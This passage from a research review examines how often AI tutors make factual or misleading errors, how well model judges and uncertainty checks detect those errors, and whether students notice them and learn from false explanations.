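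The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts' ratings. They also matched student learning poorly, and on some aspects the models tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students had learned less. Keeping only the ratings on which the models agreed unanimously didn't improve the match with learning and often made it worse. Changing the model or the prompt would not have helped much either, since the choice of model by itself explained about 5% of the variation in the mismatch, and the choice of prompt 1%.

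Hardy and Kim's study shows that 16 models can agree with one another and still be wrong. This is a particular concern for misleading statements, where the judge has to work out what a student will think. The study doesn't show that model judges are bad at finding false statements, because it looked at judgements of teaching quality, which are much less clear-cut than whether a ball has zero acceleration at the top of its path. The experts had also watched videos, while the models had only transcripts.

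Judges also share mistakes when they apply rubrics to individual texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models judge 84 cases that a model built for such decisions had confidently got wrong. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. However, human raters had disagreed with one another on 67 of the 84 cases, so many of these may not be clear errors.

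Clearer instructions may make the judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. This happened in *Agreement Without Alignment*, where a language model clarified the rubrics without seeing any human marks. A team that tuned its rubric until several judges gave the same marks could easily mistake that agreement for an improvement.

### Checks without a reference answer

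Some automatic checks use signs of a model's uncertainty about its answer and need no reference solution or human marks. Perez and colleagues tried two of these checks for future versions of ChemTAsk.

The first check, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

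H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a tutor answers the rising-ball question ten times and always says that gravity is the only force, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If it adds a fading push in five of the ten answers, there are two equal groups and the entropy is 0.69. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

In the second check, P(True), the model first generates several possible answers, then evaluates whether its main answer is true. The result is the probability it assigns to "true".

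Perez and colleagues tested both checks on paragraph-length answers in biological chemistry. Nearly everything GPT-4o wrote had a P(True) score indicating certainty, so this check could hardly separate good answers from bad ones. Semantic entropy varied more, but when the researchers read the answers with the highest entropy, they found both possible fabrications and responses to questions with several valid answers. A student who asks for an example of a fluorescent protein might get a different correct answer each time. High entropy is therefore a reason to check an answer, and Perez and colleagues suggest showing the entropy to students so they can ask follow-up questions.

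Neither check works well on an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had four language models answer science questions and collected 15 extra answers to each question. They compared errors that stayed the same in all the answers with errors that varied. Each score in the table is the chance that a check rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

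| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.88 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.76 | 0.53–0.66 |

Semantic entropy misses repeated errors because it measures only variation, and a wrong answer that never changes has an entropy of zero. P(True) does slightly better, but it relies on the same knowledge that produced the error. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. These checks may become less useful as tutors improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated ones.

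A second model can help detect errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues detected repeated errors better when they added information from inside another model, especially a larger one from a different company. These results can be consistent with the evidence that judges share mistakes, because a science question has many possible wrong answers, while a pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way. Judges also all use the same rubric, which may lead them to the same mistake.

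GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to the drone question in all 30 attempts, so the semantic entropy of its choices would have been zero. Anyone with the official answer would have noticed the error on the first attempt.

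## Comparing published error rates

Published error rates for AI tutors range from about one message in 700 to more than half of all conversations. Of the studies compared here, only the physics trial and the Physics Olympiad study graded science tutoring; the rest covered other subjects. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a UK trial that Google ran with Eedi, an online mathematics platform. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models as algebra tutors. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) recorded children who talked to Gemini while learning Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. SmartTest is a chatbot for law students.

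| Study | Tutor | Subject | Unit | What counted as an error | Who graded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics trial, April 2025 | GPT-4o | Physics | Conversation of three rounds | Definitively wrong statement | Physics graduate students | 20% |
| | | | | Misleading or ambiguous statement | | 37% |
| Physics Olympiad study, 2025 | GPT-4o | Physics | All feedback to one student on one problem | Any error in physics or mathematics | A researcher and an assistant, jointly | 20% |
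| Mock exam at LMU Munich, November 2025 | GPT-4 | Statistics | Piece of feedback | Anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner | Two researchers | 7% |
| Gupta and colleagues, March 2025 | Five OpenAI models | Algebra | Conversation | Any mistake | Two reviewers | 43% (GPT-4o alone: 25%) |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, December 2025 | LearnLM | School mathematics | Message | Factual error | Supervising tutors | 0.14% |
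| Jacobs and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by voice | Programming | Message | Central factual error | The researchers | 17% |
| | | | | Imprecise, or misleading through omission | | 19% |
| SmartTest evaluation | SmartTest | Law | Conversation about a problem scenario | Errors, including praise for wrong answers | – | 40–54% |
| | | | Conversation about a short question | | | 6–27% |

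### Putting the rates on a common unit

The choice of unit can greatly change an error rate. In the Scratch study, 36% of Gemini's messages about the task were wrong, imprecise or misleading. The 23 sessions averaged 51 such messages, and every session contained at least one flawed message, so the error rate per session was 100%.

Google's 2024 report on LearnLM had already checked facts message by message, and per-message error rates are the easiest to convert. The table below covers only false statements and uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes that errors are independent.

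| Tutor | Messages with a false statement | Three-message conversations | Twenty-message conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, school mathematics | 0.14% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, physics trial | About 7% | About 20% | About 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Scratch | 17% | 43% | 98% |

Even over 20 messages, LearnLM's rate is far below the physics tutor's rate over three. Real LearnLM sessions were also shorter than 20 messages. The researchers analysed 467 sessions, so the 3,617 drafts average eight or fewer per session, and the five errors affected at most about 1% of sessions.

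After both rates are converted to errors per message, the physics tutor's is still about 50 times LearnLM's. The remaining possible explanations are differences in how carefully people looked for errors, what they counted as an error, how much each tutor said, what it had to work out for itself, and which model it used.

### Approving drafts and reading for errors

The UK trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform opened a chat and randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM. In LearnLM sessions, one of 17 experienced teachers read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. They approved 2,691 drafts (74%) and edited or replaced the other 926.

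After the trial, the tutors reviewed the altered drafts and flagged five as factually wrong.

| What the draft got wrong | The tutor's change | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| It gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 | Changed 2 to 3 | Mathematical error |
| It contained the Chinese word for "triangle" | Deleted the word | Language error |
| It asked the student for "those three numbers" | Changed "three" to "two" | Hallucination |
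| It said the student had chosen the answer "Certain" | Changed "Certain" to "Impossible" | Hallucination |
| It gave the value of the student's new answer, C, as 0.3 | Changed 0.3 to 0.5 and rewrote the question | Hallucination |

A hallucination is something a language model invents. All three hallucinations in the paper misstated a detail of the problem or the conversation. Only one of the 3,617 drafts contained what the paper calls a mathematical error, so a grader who counted only false statements about mathematics would report a rate of 0.03%.

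The true rate could be higher, because the review covered only the drafts that tutors had altered and would have missed any false statement a tutor approved. Tutors were also working under time pressure. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 chose support for several students at once. A tutor deciding whether a draft is good enough to send while other students wait will probably notice fewer errors than a grader searching for them with a rubric.

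Nobody counted misleading statements either. The tutors made about a third of their edits mainly to improve "factual or contextual clarity", affecting roughly 310 drafts, or 9% of all drafts. In one case, the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with a question about how many students were in the class. The original question was only hard to follow, but some other drafts in this group may have been misleading.

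Missed errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. To match the physics tutor's rate, about 250 of LearnLM's drafts would have to contain a false statement, and the tutors would have caught only 2% of them. It is hard to believe that experienced teachers who read every message missed so many. Google and Eedi could settle the question by having graders check a sample of the approved drafts. The graders should be independent, because both organisations have an interest in a low figure.

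### Short questions and long explanations

LearnLM had fewer opportunities to be wrong than the physics tutor, which gave long explanations with everyday examples and analogies. LearnLM was instructed to keep messages to one line where possible, ask one question at a time and never give the student the answer. In one typical draft, "Nearly! −8 − 4 is?", only the verdict "Nearly!" could be false.

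If the physics tutor's messages contained ten times as many checkable statements as LearnLM's, the gap between the two tutors' error rates would shrink from about fiftyfold per message to about fivefold per statement. Nobody has counted the statements in either set of transcripts, so the actual gap per statement is unknown.

The best comparison of short and long tasks comes from law, not science. SmartTest made errors in about 40% to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios, in which students apply the law to a set of facts, and in 6% to 27% of those about short questions. But scenarios are also harder, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from longer explanations and how much from more difficult reasoning.

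Short messages can still be inaccurate. In the Scratch study, Gemini's messages had a median length of 34 words, and 17% of them contained a central factual error.

### Correct final answers and faulty steps

Error rates also depend on how graders define an error, and the algebra study shows how much a narrow definition can miss. Gupta and colleagues first gave each model 110 college algebra problems to solve alone, and GPT-4o got 107 right (97.3%). Evaluators then posed as students, gave each model the same 30 problems without solutions, and asked it to guide them without revealing the answer.

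Two reviewers read all 150 conversations and marked a conversation incorrect if it contained any mistake. On average, they judged 56.6% entirely correct.

| Model | Correct answers when solving alone | Correct final answers when tutoring | Conversations with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 93% | 75% |
| o1-mini | 92% | 87% | 50% |
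| o1-preview | 86% | 90% | 62% |

GPT-4o reached a wrong final answer in only 2 of its 30 tutoring conversations, but reviewers found a mistake in 6 or 9 of them, depending on the reviewer. Most of its faulty conversations therefore ended with the right answer. Across the five models, the reviewers noted wrong intermediate steps and correct answers that the tutor rejected, some only because of their form, such as √4 instead of 2.

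For o1-preview, one reviewer found mistakes in 8 conversations and the other in 15, so its error rate could be 27% or 50%. Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for these marks, but this can't be right if it covers all 150 conversations. The reviewers' totals for the five models show that they disagreed on at least 18 conversations, which limits kappa to about 0.76. That is still good agreement, but it leaves more doubt about the rates for individual models.

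Several of the rates are closer together under a broader definition of error. In the physics trial, between 37% and 57% of conversations contained a wrong, misleading or ambiguous statement. This range includes the 43% of algebra conversations with a mistake and overlaps most of SmartTest's range for problem scenarios, where the count included false confirmations. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the conversations differed in length and subject. But it suggests that the physics tutor's 20% is lower than the others mainly because its graders counted misleading statements separately.

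### What the tutor has to work out for itself

LearnLM received an unusual amount of help. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so the platform could give LearnLM the student's probable misconception, along with the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the correct answer. In the physics trial, GPT-4o had the correct answer but had to infer the misconception from the student's own explanation, and the graders said it often failed.

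Mathematics also suits this kind of support. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* acknowledges that its questions had precise answers and warns that its results provide little evidence about interpretive subjects such as history or literature. Introductory physics has precise answers too, but explaining them often requires facts and everyday examples that aren't in the question. The chatbots' much lower scores on physics problems with figures suggest that diagrams are another source of error.

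The Scratch study shows that a tutor can often miss mistakes when it has to work from a picture of the student's program. Twenty-three children aged 9 to 13 at a German school shared their screens with Gemini and talked to it through headsets. Most worked on two tasks, making a cat walk in a square and making a starfish move with the arrow keys. Gemini could see the screen, but it had neither the program's code nor a model solution. It sent 603 messages when the child's program contained a mistake it should have dealt with, and in 62% of them it missed the mistake altogether. In one exchange, it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't.

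Jacobs and colleagues sorted messages into three groups: factually correct, wrong on a central point, and imprecise or misleading because something was left out. One wrong message told a child to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks, although it is orange. A message in the third group explained that the cat had to go straight four times to walk in a square, but didn't mention that it also had to turn.

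Before the lessons, one of the researchers played the student and tested Gemini on 24 programs with planted mistakes, describing each mistake clearly into a studio microphone. The results allow a rare comparison between a stand-in and real students.

| Gemini's messages | Researcher playing a student | Children in class |
|---|---|---|
| Central factual error | 15% | 17% |
| Imprecise, or misleading through omission | 5% | 19% |
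| Missed an existing mistake, as a share of messages that should have dealt with one | 16% | 62% |

The share of plainly false messages hardly changed, but the share of misleading or imprecise ones roughly quadrupled. The children's messages had a median length of six words, and the most common was "yes". The children often interrupted, and the microphones sometimes picked up other people. Gemini therefore had much less information about what a child needed to hear. If the same is true in science, developers who test a tutor themselves may estimate the rate of false messages fairly well but badly underestimate the rate of misleading ones.

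These results call for caution because Google updated the model between the two tests, and the researchers had only 124 messages from the first. The researcher who ran both tests also taught the children and did most of the grading, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between graders. Several messages may concern the same uncorrected mistake. The share of fully correct messages also varied widely between children, from 46% in the worst session to 94% in the best, so a sample of only a few students could have produced almost any rate in between.

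Another voice tutor did no better. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a version of GPT-4o helped 14- and 15-year-olds with programming. Although the tutor had access to the students' code, 119 of its 416 pieces of feedback (29%) were wrong. Errors were especially common when it read code aloud.

### Older and newer models

Error rates clearly differ between models when everything else stays the same. On the same 30 algebra problems, GPT-4 made at least one mistake in 53% of conversations and GPT-4o in 25%. But newer models weren't always better. The reasoning model o1-mini, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, had the same rate as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

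Differences between models can't explain the whole spread. GPT-4o made errors in 20% of cases in both physics studies and in 25% of the algebra conversations, although the three studies differed in subject, length and grading. LearnLM, which had a much lower rate, was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than either model, but its rate per message in the Scratch study was the highest of all. LearnLM's rate was most likely low mainly because the questions were short and the background information was detailed, and partly because the checking was lenient.

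The newest model in the table of published rates is the December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but transcripts from later models exist. *StudentBench* tested 13 AI tutors on GRE preparation in summer 2026 and collected more than 175,000 messages between students and tutors. Its researchers have released their data with identifying details removed. Graders could apply the same rubric to these conversations, though the subjects are mathematics and verbal reasoning, not science.

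*StudentBench* has so far produced only indirect evidence of accuracy. Students disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers to quantitative practice problems, the highest rate of any tutor, but nobody checked who was right. Expert tutors also compared pairs of AI-written practice problems, partly on the accuracy of the examples and answer keys. The AI tutors whose problems the experts preferred tended to receive fewer disputes, so the disputes probably reflect real mistakes to some extent. But comparing two tutors shows only which is better, so it can't establish how often either one is wrong.

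In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study which found that teaching mathematics with AI was "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), probably reporting on the same study, said that one AI tool had struggled to give students high-quality feedback. "Largely accurate" can't be compared with any other result without a unit and a definition of error. The phrase could describe LearnLM, with one error in about 700 messages, or the physics tutor, which made no definitively wrong statement in 80% of its conversations.

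### How often human tutors are wrong

Whether a 20% error rate is alarming depends partly on how often a human tutor would have made mistakes in the same conversations. No More Marking, a British assessment company, points out that the UK trial didn't report an error rate for its human tutors and that there are no reliable data on how often teachers make basic errors in class.

The UK trial would have been a good place to measure this. Its analysis includes 504 sessions in which a human tutored alone, and the students' screens looked the same whether or not LearnLM was involved. Independent graders could have read messages from both kinds of session without knowing who wrote them. They would have needed a large sample, because human errors in typed mathematics tutoring may also be rare. Finding no errors in about 2,200 human messages would show, with 95% confidence, only that the human rate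 was no higher than LearnLM's 0.14%. The graders could also have checked the tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts, since an edit can introduce a new mistake.

In the closest comparable study in science, ChemTAsk's answers scored slightly higher for correctness than those of human teaching assistants. This suggests that human experts also make mistakes when they answer difficult questions under time pressure, but the average scores don't give an error rate for ChemTAsk or the assistants. The assistants also wrote single answers to emailed questions, whereas a tutor in conversation can notice a student's confusion and correct a poor explanation in the next message.

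*StudentBench* is another starting point, with 135 transcripts of human tutoring and 1,971 of AI tutoring for the same exam. But the human tutors spoke to students in video calls, while the AI tutors typed. Graders would easily tell the human transcripts from the AI ones, and they would have to decide whether to count slips of the tongue that a tutor corrects at once as errors.

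## Whether students notice the errors and what they learn from them

A wrong explanation probably does less harm if the student notices the error. If students usually noticed errors, developers could also find most of them by reading complaints, which would be cheaper than paying graders. The evidence on whether students notice is mixed, partly because researchers asked some students to judge finished solutions and tested others while they were trying to learn from the tutor.

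### What a rating measures

Students usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so their ratings reflect how an explanation seemed to them. Students in the Physics Olympiad study rated incorrect feedback almost as highly for correctness as correct feedback. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, looked more closely at what such ratings depend on.

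Researchers gave 102 physics students at the University of Göttingen three mechanics questions, each with four answers to rate. The students thought that ChatGPT had written all four, but the researchers had written one of them as a sample solution. The other three answers to each question came from an early version of ChatGPT and were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

On the two easier questions, students rated the sample solution clearly above the other answers. The hardest question asked why scraps of paper in a stirred glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom. One of ChatGPT's answers to it got ratings closer to the sample solution's than any other answer in the study. Dahlkemper and colleagues think this was because it contained no wrong statements and seemed to answer the question.

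Like physics staff, students who expected to do well on the easier questions rated the faulty answers further below the sample solution than other students did. On the hardest question, students' expectations made almost no difference, perhaps because the problem was new to nearly everyone. Ratings for accuracy tended to rise with ratings for language, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. A high accuracy rating may therefore partly reflect fluent writing, which language models produce whether or not they are right. The correlations don't prove this, since a student who finds an answer convincing may rate everything about it highly.

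### When students have to judge a solution

Students can do much better when someone asks them directly whether a solution is correct. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) looked for questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong, then showed students some of its solutions.

The model received screenshots of multiple-choice questions and answered each question 100 times with a single letter. It scored 76% on 20 mechanics questions from the Force Concept Inventory and 57% on 26 questions from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. It answered eleven of the mechanics questions correctly every time and three incorrectly every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 runs. A student who checked such an answer by asking again would get the same answer and might take the repetition as confirmation.

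The survey covered 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. Each student judged whether each of four solutions was correct. Each solution gave the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief reason.

| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
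| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 cases (92%), but they also rejected right solutions in 16 of 76 cases (21%), so they were more often too suspicious than too trusting. The paper's text partly contradicts these numbers. One passage describes students as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, and the paper concludes that students don't reliably detect wrong solutions. The survey included only two wrong solutions, though, and another pair might have given a very different result.

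Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting errors (a correlation of −0.36). But they calculated the correlation from each student's total number of correct judgements, and in 16 of the 22 mistaken judgements, the student had rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may therefore have missed more errors or rejected more correct solutions.

Students probably reject some correct solutions because the solutions look unfamiliar. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), researchers checked 20 solutions that students had obtained from chatbots and found them all correct. Yet one student was reluctant to accept a solution because it used vectors and "that is not the way we are solving it in class". Another didn't think the solution was wrong but worried that it skipped important steps. This worry was especially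 common among students who hadn't reached a consistent result themselves.

### When students are learning from the chatbot

Students detected far fewer errors when they were still learning the subject. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues studied people learning introductory statistics, not science. They programmed a chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topics the participants were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, could consult the chatbot as they wished while they worked through practice problems, and they could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems with it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

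According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, participants had on average about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the large drop in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers didn't assign people to groups entirely at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Participants also answered the practice problems during the learning session, so their scores may partly reflect copying wrong information rather than what they would remember later.

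Interviews with participants help explain why so few of them checked. Some looked something up only if the chatbot contradicted what they already believed, so they would miss errors that matched their own. For example, a student who thinks the hand keeps pushing a thrown ball as it rises has no reason to question a tutor that agrees. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better because it sounded confident and they were new to the topic.

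The difference between 92% and 15% is less surprising given the two groups' tasks. Deutsch and Oca asked students about every solution, half of the solutions were wrong, and the students had already met the subject. The statistics learners had to decide for themselves which replies to doubt while learning the material. Ordinary tutoring is more like the statistics learners' task, but usually offers no bonus for finding mistakes.

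Complaints would be a poor substitute for grading in either situation. If 200 of 1,000 explanations were wrong and learners reported 15% of the wrong ones, a developer would hear about only 30. If students instead judged every explanation, as accurately as the engineering students did, they would reject about 184 of the wrong ones and about 168 of the 800 right ones. Nearly half of their complaints would be mistaken, and a physicist would have to read them all to find out which.

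Complaint rates can also mislead a developer comparing courses. In the statistics study, non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. A tutor could therefore receive fewer complaints in a course with many such students even if it made as many mistakes there.

### What students learn from false explanations

In mathematics, some students have learned from feedback that was entirely false. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial in which 252 learners worked on twelve problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either no feedback or AI feedback with errors in none, half or all of the messages.

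Learners improved significantly whether all the feedback was correct or all of it was false, and both groups improved more than learners without feedback. Each lesson used the same two questions before and after the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing a question twice. Repetition alone can't explain why the groups with feedback improved more, because the group without feedback also saw the questions twice.

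Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. Learners who received only false feedback spent more time and reported more confusion than those who received none, and learners rated feedback as less accurate when more of it was false. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. The results for usefulness are unclear because the published summary reports both that learners found the entirely false feedback the most useful and that usefulness fell as errors increased.

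The trial is less reassuring about real tutors than it first appears, because learners have fewer chances to discover that a source is unreliable when it is usually right than when every message is wrong. The group with errors in half its feedback was closer to the situation with a real tutor, and the summary reports no significant improvement for that group. But with roughly 60 learners in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

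Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, also found that wrong explanations can be better than none. Participants practised high-school mathematics and then answered new, similar questions without help. Those who had read incorrect explanations learned more than those who had seen only the correct answers, but less than those who had read correct explanations. The errors included faulty arithmetic and wrong final answers. A reader can still learn a method from a worked solution with an arithmetic slip, but perhaps not from an explanation based on a false concept.

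A trial with medical students had the opposite result. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 111 students who had not yet begun their main hospital training to three equal groups. One group received correct AI explanations, another misleading ones, and the third none. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Solan's news report on the trial, *Study* (2026), describes the misleading explanations as plausible arguments that often started from accurate facts and reached a wrong conclusion.

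| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that students given misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong option for about 64% of all questions (0.91 × 0.70), compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount, so confidence ratings would not have revealed which group had received false information.

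Students without explanations chose the right option 21% of the time and the wrong option that the explanations promoted 20% of the time. Guessing among five options would give roughly the same result, so the questions were probably far too hard for them. They had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

The lack of benefit from correct explanations is harder to explain. Students could read them while answering, so even a student who understood nothing could have copied the answer if the explanation made it obvious. Yet they chose the right option only 23% of the time. The correct explanations may have been less explicit about which option to choose, or harder to follow. If so, the trial doesn't show that false explanations are generally more powerful than true ones. It does show that a persuasive wrong explanation can lead beginners to a wrong answer they would not otherwise have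 chosen, but there was no later test without the explanations to show whether students went on believing what they had read.

### What might explain the mixed results

In the physics trial, Weijers and colleagues had told students that the AI was fallible, which may be one reason its errors did no visible harm. But the statistics learners knew to look for problems, and most still missed them.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a warning about AI mistakes with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The students practised algebra with a program in which a cartoon fox gave hints. Some read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully. The hints were the same for everyone and contained no errors.

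The warning that the program might be wrong led students to ask it for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 without the warning, but they made about as many mistakes and took about as long. The researchers couldn't report test scores because many students missed the final test when classes were cancelled. Because the program made no errors, the study also couldn't test whether warned students catch more of them.

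Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always sounded uncertain, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't show learners which replies to check, and may make them doubt correct ones too. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but didn't make them consult other sources more.

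Training students to spot errors may not be enough. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after specific training.

There is more evidence that **prior knowledge** helps protect people from AI errors. In the statistics study, errors reduced practice scores most among people who knew least about the subject, and Li suggests introducing chatbots only after students have learned the basics. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while experienced doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

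But knowledge may help students notice errors without changing how much they learn. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising false feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the feedback affected their improvement. Researchers also can't assign years of experience at random, so some of these differences may have other causes.

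**Answering before seeing the explanation** may also protect students. In the skin experiment, laypeople and doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Kumar and colleagues found that AI explanations helped people most when they had tried the problem first. Students in the physics trial chose an answer and explained it in writing before the tutor replied, whereas the medical students could see the explanation while they answered. In an editorial on the medical trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also suggest that students may benefit more from working through cases with AI under supervision than from reading ready-made answers.

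**The subject of the error** also differed between the studies. The medical explanations supported a wrong answer to the question the student was answering, and the statistics chatbot's errors were about the topic the learner was practising. In the physics trial, an error could be about a side issue. If a tutor gives the wrong height for a thrown ball, the student can still learn that gravity is the only force on it. None of these experiments compared equally serious errors about the tested idea and about a side issue in similar students, so this possible explanation for the different results remains untested.

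**Seeing the correct answer** could also affect what students learn, for a similar reason. The physics tutor steered students towards the correct option, while the misleading medical explanations led to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing wrong explanations with correct answers shown alone. A cleaner test would give two groups the same wrong explanation and show only one group the correct answer. It would also need a question that depends on the reasoning, because students could otherwise succeed by remembering the answer.

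**Delay before the test** is the least explored possibility. The medical students answered with the explanations still available, and students in the physics trial took their test straight after the conversations. Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future research. A false idea may fade within days, especially if a teacher later contradicts it. But a student may remember the tutor's claim and forget having doubted it, and a same-day test would then understate the harm the error did.
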